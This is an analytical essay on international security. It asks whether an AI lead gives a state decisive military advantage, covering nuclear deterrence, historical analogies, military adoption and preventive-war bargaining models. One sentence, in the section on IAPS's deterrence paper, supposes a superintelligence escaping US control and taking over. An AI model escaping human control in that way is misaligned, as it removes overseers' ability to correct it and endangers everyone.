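Even under assumptions of the fastest economic growth, an AI lead takes years to produce a much larger economy, but it might bring military advantages sooner. If better AI let one state disable its rival's armed forces, a larger GDP would not help the rival much.

Writers on AI call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other advantages great enough to let their holder dominate the world. An AI lead could fall far short of this and still matter in power transition theory, in which war becomes a danger once a dissatisfied challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's power.

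### How AI might help to win a war

AI that finds flaws in software could help a state break into the networks that run an enemy's air defences, satellites and communications. AI that examines satellite images and intercepted signals could find targets that human analysts miss, because armed forces already collect more data than their analysts can read. Autonomous drones could let a state field far more weapons than it has trained operators for. AI could also speed up weapons research. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine a state with AGI putting the equivalent of tens of millions of brilliant scientists to work on hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons.

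The most ambitious claims concern nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, and design a defence that stops any missiles a rival could still launch after a first strike. A state with these abilities would have what they call a strategic monopoly on power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might knock out a rival's command centres very quickly, and that even the impression that a state can find its rival's weapons could undermine deterrence.

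### Fearon's nuclear argument

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon thinks such claims neglect how nuclear weapons changed war. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that a nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so it can do this even while losing on the battlefield.

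A nuclear-armed state's protection is its second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Once it has this ability, the size of its army and economy matters much less. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Before 1945, a state this small and poor would have needed a powerful ally to survive.

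Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake. AGI would change this only if it gave its owner either the ability to disarm the other side in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

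A disarming strike against a well-prepared rival has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at almost the same moment. Fearon points out that this involves thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse the whole attack. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 targets, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 percent sure of complete success, it would need a 99.99 percent chance against each target. A method that worked against every submarine at once would improve the odds, but a single hidden flaw in it could leave them all intact.

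The defender can make the attack harder at little cost by building decoys, hiding launchers in tunnels and moving them at random times. If submarines could be detected anywhere in the ocean, it could put missile submarines in a large lake such as Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. Fearon also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from so many sensors could be too hard for any computer, however good its software.

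An attacker might try to hack the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks and protect the remaining radio links with printed tables of random codes. A successful hack would also disable the systems only temporarily, because the weapons would still exist. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and national security, describe further safeguards in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. British submarines carry letters that may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union designed a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if it detected signs that the leadership was dead.

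Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the defender's sensors. Even if a defence stopped every missile, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send them into its ports on unmanned submarines. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defence.

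A state with AGI could therefore have a far larger economy and far better conventional forces than a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to invade it safely. Its army might win every battle on the way to the rival's capital, but the state could lose several of its own cities to nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks nuclear weapons also limit coercion, because the rival can respond to a threat to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war.

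Fearon expects AGI to matter in war. It could help a state beat an enemy without nuclear weapons, or seize marginal territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to keep. By improving targeting, it could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that defenders would benefit more if both sides had AGI, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance.

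He admits that his argument fails if AGI can do anything. An AGI that could control the minds of a country's leaders would defeat any nuclear deterrent, but then nuclear deterrence would not be the main worry. His case is convincing for less powerful AI, because the attacker has to succeed almost everywhere while the defender needs only a few surviving weapons. It is less convincing on timing, because most of his countermeasures take a while to put in place and the defender has to know that it needs them.

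### Could the defender fall too far behind?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have been possible but too expensive. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but only for the AI leader. He supposes that the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 while the follower's missiles still cost $1 million, so the leader would spend a tenth as much as the follower.

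The fall he describes in the interceptor's price, from $10 million to $100,000, is a hundredfold saving, not a tenfold one. A tenfold saving would bring the price down only to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Even that looks optimistic on his own evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies, where production makes up 31 to 51 percent of spending. If AI made all their research and administration free but left production costs unchanged, their total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three.

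Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth when an enemy launches. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that takes superintelligence seriously, says the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to be reasonably sure of destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At Pimpale's price of $100,000 each, those interceptors would cost $160 million, or 160 times the price of a $1 million missile. Real long-range missiles cost far more than $1 million, so the true ratio would be lower, but a rival could still overwhelm the system by launching many missiles from one area.

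Pimpale is more persuasive about surveillance. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Large constellations of radar and laser satellites, supported by underwater drones, might make it much harder for submarines to hide. But rivals would see the satellites go up years before the system was complete.

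Rival states might not see an improvement in software. Winter-Levy points out that a state could suddenly become much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, and others might not know. He thinks the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt. In a partial precedent, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines rather well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, but never well enough for a disarming strike.

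An attacker may also be willing to settle for less than complete success. Scholars who favour what they call damage limitation think that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The number of warheads that get through is

warheads fired × share that survives the first strike × share that gets past the defences

where the first term counts every warhead the defender would have fired if nobody had attacked it. China has about 600 warheads. If it would have fired all of them, and an American strike destroyed 90 percent and missile defences stopped 80 percent of the rest, 12 would still get through. With 95 percent success at both stages, one or two would.

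This is the most serious reply to Fearon because it combines two systems, neither of which has to be perfect. A president would still have to accept the probable loss of several cities in exchange for victory, based on estimates that nobody can test. Most academic specialists think such an advantage would mean little, while US policy has long aimed to limit damage where it can. A leader already convinced that a nuclear war was about to start might see the choice differently from one at peace.

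*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons can protect a state without advanced AI of its own only temporarily. Without attacking openly, a state with a large enough AI lead could make a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, until its rival had little left to defend. But the essay acknowledges that nobody can be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

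According to the essay, small nuclear powers would be the easiest to dominate, and Russia, which has a huge arsenal but almost no AI industry, could gradually lose its influence. China would probably be safe because it can use its own AI to protect its weapons. A follower that is four to eight months behind can probably design better decoys, quieter submarines and more secure networks about as fast as the leader learns to defeat the old ones. China's position is important for power transition theory because China is the only plausible challenger to the United States.

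Goldstein and Salib suggest that if nuclear deterrence holds, an AI lead might still help a country win proxy wars. Nuclear powers have generally not used or threatened to use nuclear weapons in each other's proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces can usually expect to win. If the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory, but it might no longer be able to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. That would be a real change in power, but a much smaller one than world domination.

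### The American nuclear monopoly

No country's lead in AI has yet given it a military advantage close to the one the United States had when it alone had atomic bombs. That monopoly lasted from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. This is at least six times as long as the present American lead in AI models. The Soviet Union also had no atomic bombs in that period, whereas China has models nearly as good as America's.

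The United States seems to have gained little in bargaining from its nuclear monopoly. The clearest possible gain came in August 1945, when Stalin asked to occupy part of the Japanese island of Hokkaido, Truman refused, and Stalin dropped the plan. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, considers whether the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had intimidated Stalin, but he may have had other reasons. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* argues that revisionist historians overstated how much such diplomatic aims influenced Truman's decision to use the bomb.

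Later Soviet behaviour suggests that the bomb did little to make Stalin yield. He tightened his control over eastern Europe, backed the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June, all while only the Americans had atomic weapons. The monopoly may have helped to prevent more serious Soviet aggression. It reassured western Europe while the United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and the Soviet Union did not attack the aircraft that supplied Berlin.

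This was partly because the United States had the atomic bomb before it had a usable nuclear force. It owned about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and around 50 at the end of 1948. According to Sandboxx's *Could America Have Taken Over the World After WWII*, a 1945 military study concluded that destroying the Soviet war machine would take at least 39 bombs. To reach Moscow, American bombers had to take off from Britain or somewhere closer. In 1948 the Air Force introduced a bomber with a range of 10,000 miles, but it did not consider the bomber fully operational until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

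A more aggressive government could have built bombs faster. But Winter-Levy says American leaders also doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and did not want to start another war. Better technology would not have removed these political limits.

The Soviet test that ended the American nuclear monopoly surprised even the Americans who had more or less predicted its date. It was only the ninth nuclear explosion ever (Carnegie Council, 2010). Spies inside the American programme had helped the Soviets, as had knowing that a bomb would work. An AI follower has both advantages and can also query the leader's product.

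In a chapter of *The War Ledger*, Organski and Kugler compared the outcomes of crises with the predictions of deterrence theory and concluded that states facing each other with nuclear weapons did not behave as predicted. They also argued that nuclear arsenals had not changed the underlying structure of international power, which still depended on growth and political capacity. If nuclear weapons did not change that structure, a modest lead in AI models probably would not either.

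The small effect of adding nuclear weapons to CINC, a finding that Fisunoglu and colleagues take from Charles Doran's 1991 work, points the same way. During a monopoly, though, the effect would be large. One state would have the whole world total of the new component, so its score would become

(6 × old score + 1) / 7

The American score in the late 1940s would have risen from roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and the Soviet score would have fallen by a seventh, so Soviet power would have dropped by more than a third relative to American power. The ranking would have stayed the same because the United States was already well ahead. If the component simply recorded which states had the bomb, the American score would have fallen back to about 0.33 when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, losing roughly 70 percent of the gain.

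The American nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms to a determined Soviet Union, but this case cannot show what a lead in one weapon would do between two states near parity. By Maddison's estimates, Soviet output was about a third of American output in 1950. Power transition theory predicts peace when the dominant state is that far ahead, with or without a nuclear monopoly.

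AI also differs from the atomic bomb in a way that favours the leader. AI already helps with AI research and might help with weapons research too, whereas an atomic bomb did not help scientists build a better one. The comparison would mislead if this feedback grew strong enough that a follower months behind in AI was generations behind in weapons.

### The Dreadnought

Britain and Germany were much closer to parity in 1906, when the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*. The battleship carried ten 12-inch guns, while its predecessors usually carried four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. These advantages made existing battleships obsolete, including Britain's own.

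Britain had the largest navy, with about twice as many older battleships as Germany, but the dreadnought removed much of that advantage because both countries started building the new ships from close to zero. The British admiralty went ahead with the dreadnought partly because American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so waiting would not have preserved Britain's advantage.

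Germany completed its first dreadnought in October 1909, nearly three years after Britain. It also had to widen the Kiel Canal so the larger ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea, and the work took until the summer of 1914. By the outbreak of war, Britain had about 20 dreadnought battleships and Germany about 13.

Britain's three-year technical lead helped at the start, but its shipyards and tax revenue decided the race. Parliament paid for eight new ships in 1909 after a public panic about German building, and by 1912 Germany was moving money back to its army. This outcome fits Organski's view of power very well. In long-cycle theory, the ships themselves would matter more, because a new type of warship could change the balance of naval strength directly.

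An AI breakthrough could reset a military balance in the same way. If cheap autonomous drones could reliably sink aircraft carriers, the United States would lose more than China because it has more carriers, even if American companies had designed the best drones. CSET's argument about innovation implies that the AI leader does not necessarily gain from the change it causes. In a race to build the replacements, China's shipyards and factories might matter more than a few months' lead in software.

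### From a better model to a stronger force

Before a new AI model can help a military fight, somebody has to turn it into a weapon or a planning tool, test it, buy it, connect it to existing systems, train people to use it and change how units operate. If the product is a physical weapon, factories also have to make enough of them to affect a campaign.

Building military hardware is very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, America's next missile submarine. Construction of the first one began in 2020, the navy expects to finish it in 2031, and the class will serve until late in the century. The paper describes the risk that an adversary with fast AI research could find ways to defeat a submarine long before its owner could redesign it. But slow construction also protects the defender, because the attacker needs ships, satellites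 and missiles of its own to exploit the results of its AI research.

Suppose an armed force replaces 5 percent of its equipment each year. If its new designs are better than its rival's for eight months, only about 3 percent of its equipment will be of the better design when the rival catches up. But a force can install better software on thousands of machines in a day, so a short AI lead is most likely to matter in cyber operations and intelligence analysis. Defenders in those areas can also update their own software quickly.

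*The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains why some armed forces adopt innovations and others do not. In his adoption-capacity theory, adopting an innovation requires money and organisational capital, which is the ability to accept disruptive change. The money needed depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational capital tends to be greater in forces that experiment a lot, define their main task broadly and have had less time to become set in their ways.

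Whether a technology demands more money or more reorganisation affects how long a first mover stays ahead. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required relatively little reorganisation, so a rich and determined state could copy them. Aircraft carriers required both money and new ways of fighting. Britain built the first true carriers, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use them better. Germany's Blitzkrieg in 1940 likewise owed more to how Germany organised its tanks, aircraft and radios than to the machines themselves, since France had good tanks too.

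Horowitz argued in 2018 that military uses of commercial AI would probably spread quickly between countries, because AI models are easy to copy and closely related to civilian products. Reorganising armed forces to use them is harder. If he is right, the advantage goes to the armed force that reorganises first, which might belong to the country that is behind in AI. This closely resembles Ding's argument about economies, but armies have a stronger incentive to change because they can lose a war.

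American experience fits the theory fairly well. In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. The United States already led in AI models, so a lack of good models was not the main obstacle. Buying frontier AI has been easier. In July 2025, the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together they are worth at most $800 million, less than 0.1 percent of a year's defence budget, although the Pentagon also spends heavily on AI through other programmes.

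China is adopting military AI without having the best models. The Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, cites a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. SIPRI found that China was putting AI into the systems that manage its warships, using language models to assess threats, and developing autonomous vehicles for surveillance and attack. In 2025 the state-owned arms company Norinco presented a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's models.

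These reports describe what China has built or announced, but contain little information about how well any of it would work in battle. China last fought a major war in 1979, so its officers have had few chances to learn which new methods work in combat. American forces have more combat experience, but they have also invested more in older weapons, and every service has people whose careers depend on those weapons. There is no good public evidence yet about which side is adopting AI faster where it would matter most in combat.

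Ukraine provides better evidence about adoption than either of them. It has no frontier AI developer, yet its forces used drones to hold back a much larger army. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, similarly concludes that AGI may be of most military value to the country that uses it to make its arms industry far more efficient. Doing that would depend on politics and organisation at least as much as on the quality of the AI.

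### Does military strength alone count as power?

Under Organski's theory, a purely military AI lead would add little to a country's power. The theory treats an army that is unusually strong for a modest economy, such as the Soviet Union's, as a temporary effect of spending.

Yet the Soviet Union had real power while it existed. It held half of Europe for more than forty years and forced the United States to plan around it. A theory that gives no separate weight to military strength can explain how the Cold War ended better than how it unfolded. If AI gave China control of the seas around Taiwan for ten years, that would matter to most people in the region even if it made no difference to GDP.

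The other theories of rise and decline would more readily count such an advantage as power. Gilpin would count it directly, and long-cycle theory would count AI that decided naval battles even if it did nothing for farms or hospitals. Under all of them, the advantage would still have to work in more than one kind of operation and outlast the follower's next few models. A cyber weapon that stopped working once the enemy patched its software would meet neither condition.

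Fearon's argument also challenges power transition theories themselves. If a secure second strike prevents any state from conquering a nuclear rival, then neither leading that rival in AI nor overtaking it in GDP would make conquest possible. Power transition scholars reply that nuclear deterrence can break down, particularly when a dissatisfied state near parity thinks the stakes are worth the risk. No two great powers have fought an all-out war since 1945, as Fearon would expect, but there have been too few transitions between nuclear powers to test the scholars' reply.

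Both arguments allow for wars over limited stakes, such as Taiwan or the South China Sea. A military AI lead could affect the outcome of such a war within a few years if the leader had turned it into weapons and trained people to use them. The lead would matter most in Copeland's theory. A state that had better armed forces for a few years because of AI, but a weaker economy than its rival, would be in much the same position as Germany in 1914 as Copeland describes it.

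## Would states act before the shift shows in any measure?

In Copeland's account, Germany went to war in 1914 because its leaders expected Russia to outgrow it. CINC, GDP and net resources would not have recorded that expectation. Leaders who expect a rival's AI to make it far stronger could likewise act while every measure still shows the old balance.

Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. In a preemptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes the other side is about to strike. A state with a preventive motive may not expect to be attacked for many years, or at all. It may just fear the demands a stronger rival could make.

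### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two states should both prefer an agreement that gives each roughly what it could expect to win by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives three possible reasons they sometimes fail to reach one. States may hide their real strength or resolve to get better terms, they may be unable to divide the thing in dispute, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement. Political scientists call the last of these a commitment problem.

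Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible things are also problems of trust. Two states could settle such a dispute with a lottery weighted by their chances of winning a war, but nobody could make the loser accept the result.

A change in relative power creates the same difficulty. A rising state would like to promise never to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to believe it. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand new terms, and no court can stop it.

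Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 points a year for ten years. If they fight now, the declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning and the rising state 40 percent. War destroys a fifth of the value in every remaining year, and the winner keeps the rest. On average, a war now gives the declining state 0.6 × 800 = 480 points and the rising state 320. It also destroys 200 points that they could have shared.

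The ten years can be split into two periods, the first year and the next nine. At the start of the second period, the rising state's chance of winning goes up. It won't accept less for those nine years than it could expect to win by fighting, so it can't credibly promise the declining state more than the remainder. The most the declining state can get by waiting is that remainder plus all 100 points from the first year.

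| Rising state's later chance of winning | What it could win by fighting later | Most the declining state can get by waiting | What the declining state can win by fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 432 | 568 | 480 | Peace |
| 70% | 504 | 496 | 480 | Peace |
| 80% | 576 | 424 | 480 | War |

In the last row, the declining state does better by fighting, even though the rising state would give up everything in dispute for a year. Both sides know all the facts and would prefer a peaceful division of the full 1,000 points to war. They fight because the rising state can't commit to the division that would prevent war.

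Powell gives a general condition for this outcome. Leaving aside any discount for the future, war results if

rising state's expected gain from war next period − its expected gain from war now > value saved by avoiding war now

If the rising state's chance of winning later is 80 percent, the left side is 576 − 320 = 256, which exceeds the 200 points that peace would save. The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because if that chance rose by only four percentage points a year, the rising state could concede enough every year to keep the peace.

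### How large would the shift have to be?

Powell also works through a version without an end date, in which the rising state's chance of winning jumps once and then stays at the new level. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state attacks when

jump in the rising state's chance of winning > d / (1 − d)

where d is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys 10 percent, a jump of about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20 percent, the jump has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no jump is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

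This is a strong argument against a deliberate nuclear war over AI, which would almost certainly destroy more than half of what the two sides were fighting over. It is much weaker against sabotage, because a cyberattack on a data centre would destroy little. A small expected shift could therefore justify one if the attacker were confident that it wouldn't escalate.

To apply the formula to an AI lead, suppose two states start out equal and each one's chance of winning is its share of their combined power. The AI leader's power would have to triple relative to the follower's to raise the leader's chance of winning by 25 points, from 50 to 75 percent. Under the highest conventional forecast of AI's effect on growth, a follower eight months behind never trails by more than 2.5 percent of output. A gap of that size would raise the leader's chance from 50 to 50.6 percent, far too little to justify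 a war.

Even if the leader built a 100-fold lead over 20 years, the extreme outcome in Sytsma's simulations, its chance of winning a war would rise by at most 6 percentage points in any one year. But the result depends on the length of a period, roughly the time two states need to agree on new terms and carry them out. If that took five years, the chance would rise by 26 points in the first period, just enough to lead to war if fighting destroyed a fifth of the value at stake.

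Military uses of AI could cause a larger jump and also reward whoever attacks first. Powell treats this as another form of the same problem, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first. If war destroys a fifth of the value of what the states are fighting over, peace breaks down once striking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points and being struck first lowers it by the same amount. AI that made surprise cyberattacks more effective could create such an advantage even if both sides had equally good models.

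### Opposite predictions about an American lead

Suppose the United States is both the dominant state and the AI leader, and AI is about to make it much more powerful. Organski's theory predicts a lower risk of war because China is moving away from parity. In bargaining theory, however, China is the declining state, even if its economy is still growing, because its chance of winning a war is about to fall. If the fall is large and sudden enough, China has a reason to act before it happens.

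Power transition theory is about how safe the world is once the gap has opened, while bargaining theory is about the period when one side can see the gap coming. A very large American lead could therefore be dangerous to establish but peaceful afterwards. A small lead that built up slowly would be fairly safe under either theory.

If China led in AI, the theories would agree more closely. The United States would be the declining state, and the two countries would also be approaching or passing through parity, depending on the measure of power.

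Neither theory says that every large shift leads to war. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a declining state doesn't know whether a rising state's aims conflict with its own. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the aims conflict. This is close to Organski's view that a satisfied state has little reason to fight, although Organski meant satisfaction with the whole international order.

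In the same model, the declining state often does best with limited containment, which stops short of war. Without containment, a hostile rising state can benefit from pretending to be friendly until it is strong enough to stop. Containment reduces what it gains by pretending, so a rising state's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. By this reasoning, moderate controls on chip exports, though unfriendly, could make war less likely.

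Copeland's work on Japan supports the opposite conclusion. According to Levy, Copeland argues that Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders foresaw economic and military decline, worsened by trade restrictions that would cut off essential resources. A chip blockade could make Chinese leaders similarly desperate if it persuaded them that they were going to fall behind permanently. The two arguments differ partly in degree, and nobody knows how severe the controls would have to be before they did more harm than good.

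### Progress that rivals can't see

In the worked example, power shifts by itself and both states can see it coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts instead result from a state's decision to invest in military strength. The other state may be able to prevent the investment by threatening to attack before it makes the investing state stronger. If the other state can observe the investment perfectly, the threat works, and neither a shift nor a war occurs.

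Kocher explains in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that delay matters in this argument because a country that decides to build nuclear weapons may need years to produce any, which gives its enemies time to attack. So it has a reason to hide the programme and present them with a finished weapon. Because the enemies know this, they may attack on suspicion alone, even if the programme doesn't exist. Debs and Monteiro interpret the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way.

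Weak evidence can be enough to make a strike worthwhile. If a state would lose 100 points from a rival's hidden project and 10 points from a strike that would certainly stop it, the strike is worthwhile once the state thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the project exists. If the strike would work only half the time, that threshold rises to 20 percent.

In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist David Lake questioned whether uncertainty caused the Iraq War, since almost everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing banned weapons. His objection is fair in that case, and it suggests that a government can start a preventive war because it is certain of something false.

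Kocher thought the argument was reassuring about China. He believed China could now shift the balance quickly only by building a navy that could operate worldwide, which would take decades and be easy to see. AI makes this less reassuring. Satellites can photograph data centres and power stations but not AI models, and a developer can keep a new model to itself for a time, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

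Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, expect most AI breakthroughs to become public quickly because companies have commercial reasons to announce them. Military uses are much harder to observe. A logistics program looks nearly the same whether it serves a retailer or an army, and to tell the difference inspectors would need access to code and data that companies and governments want to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone of arms control. Nuclear inspections avoided the problem because a visit to a reactor revealed little about a country's other forces.

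Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each side can only guess at the other's progress. She therefore suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is dangerous because it makes companies neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on both speed and openness, but a government that feared losing the race would probably give up openness first.

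Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain was unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s, but by 1939 it was increasingly confident that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. If Chinese leaders learned that an American laboratory really was close to a decisive weapon, the news would probably not calm them.

### When a preventive attack becomes likely

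Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. According to Clark, in *Import AI 430*, their framework has four variables:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

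The last variable includes coercion as well as war. A government may expect that once its rival is stronger, the rival will make intolerable demands, even if it never invades.

Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that these changes will come quickly, and that the first state to develop and adopt AGI will stay ahead. These beliefs reinforce each other, because a decisive weapon that takes 20 years to build leaves rivals time to respond, and a rapid gain that they can copy in six months may not be worth a war.

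Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting AGI first. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of the paper, analyses three scenarios and reaches the same conclusion.

A state with AGI may be more likely to attack than a state without it, probably because it knows the technology works and may have better means of attack, while the other state would have to risk war over a forecast. If so, an American lead of a few months could make the United States the more probable attacker, because its leaders could see China catching up. Power transition theory is little help in predicting this danger, because it treats the dominant state as satisfied with the existing order.

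Clark concludes that if the danger comes from leaders who believe in very powerful AI, advisers who warn them about it could increase the danger. Keeping leaders uninformed isn't necessarily safer, because leaders who learned late and from a rival's success would have less time to think.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of mutual attacks could be a source of stability. In its account, a state that bids for AI dominance would face sabotage, from interference with training runs to physical damage to data centres. Because every state knows this, none would dare make an outright bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

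States could also have motives for such attacks other than fear of losing power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the danger that the United States might fail to control a superintelligence, which could then take over. A Chinese government worried about that would have a reason to stop the project even if it trusted American intentions completely. Power transition theories don't account for this motive, because it doesn't depend on which state is ahead.

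### Beliefs and reasons for restraint

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues' work, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for war and peace than what AGI can do. Even if Fearon is right that AGI could not defeat a well-prepared nuclear power, a leader who believes otherwise might still attack. Conversely, a real breakthrough would not provoke anyone who had failed to notice it.

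For this reason, Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival feels insecure. But he recognises that companies and investors have strong reasons to exaggerate it, and they are louder than the government. Claims that help an AI company raise money could also help convince a foreign general that the time to act is running out.

Mueller also argues that the race might make leaders want to stop a rival, but they would still have to conclude that force would work and that its consequences would be acceptable. Great powers have disliked and feared one another for most of the past 80 years, but deterrence has usually kept them from attacking. He doubts that China would even want to stop American progress. It might let American companies do the expensive early research, steal or copy the results, and expect to put them to better use.

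Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds practical reasons for restraint. Neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's AI would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious time to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would be decisive.

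These are good reasons not to bomb another great power's data centres, but weaker reasons not to carry out small attacks that a state could deny. Mueller notes that a state can't easily deter such attacks by threatening retaliation if it may never find out who was responsible. Attacks that are easy to hide will often do less damage, but a few months' delay might be all the attacker wants.

Gradual progress does not remove the danger either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both hidden information and the commitment problem create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. A long series of small steps would not reassure a state that became convinced the last few would come quickly. The formulas above support the post's concern in that case, but only if the losses from war would be fairly small.

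RAND researchers have proposed ways to make an attack less tempting. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States make its AI industry harder to damage and prepare to counter new weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. A country confident that it can survive a rival's lead has less reason to prevent that lead. Spare data centres are also less threatening than new missiles, although companies may not want to pay for them.

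### Four kinds of lead

What states gain by fighting, waiting or making a deal depends on the kind of lead. A lead is convertible if the AI leader can turn it into general economic or military power, and narrow if it helps in only a few activities. It is durable if the follower can't catch up for many years, and transient if the gap soon closes. The table assumes both states know which kind of lead it is. In the last column, the challenger is the AI leader, so the dominant state is in decline.

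| Lead | Who gains by waiting | Effect of sharing the technology | Who is tempted to confront | What a declining dominant state would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible and durable | AI leader | Could prevent war, at great cost to the leader | AI follower | Contain the challenger and cut commitments, or fight early |
| Convertible and transient | AI follower, if it is safe meanwhile | Costs the leader little | AI leader | Hold out until it catches up |
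| Narrow and durable | Leader, slightly | Earns the leader money | Neither, except over limited stakes | Withdraw from exposed positions and adapt |
| Narrow and transient | AI follower | Makes little difference | Neither | Carry on as before |

#### A convertible and durable lead

The commitment problem is at its worst here. The AI leader becomes stronger every year, so it would rather negotiate later, while the follower wants to settle now. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) shows that shifts in power never lead to war in his model if the two states can negotiate over the sources of their power. States have done this by creating demilitarised zones and abandoning weapons programmes. For AI, they might limit computing power or share the best models.

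Sharing is hard to make irreversible. If the leader only lets the follower's companies use its models over the internet, it can cut them off at any time, so the follower is no more secure than before. Published weights can't be taken back, but they would be out of date within months. Advanced chips would stay useful longer, but they would also strengthen a possible enemy. Mueller warns that sharing technology may reduce a rival's hostility while increasing its ability to attack.

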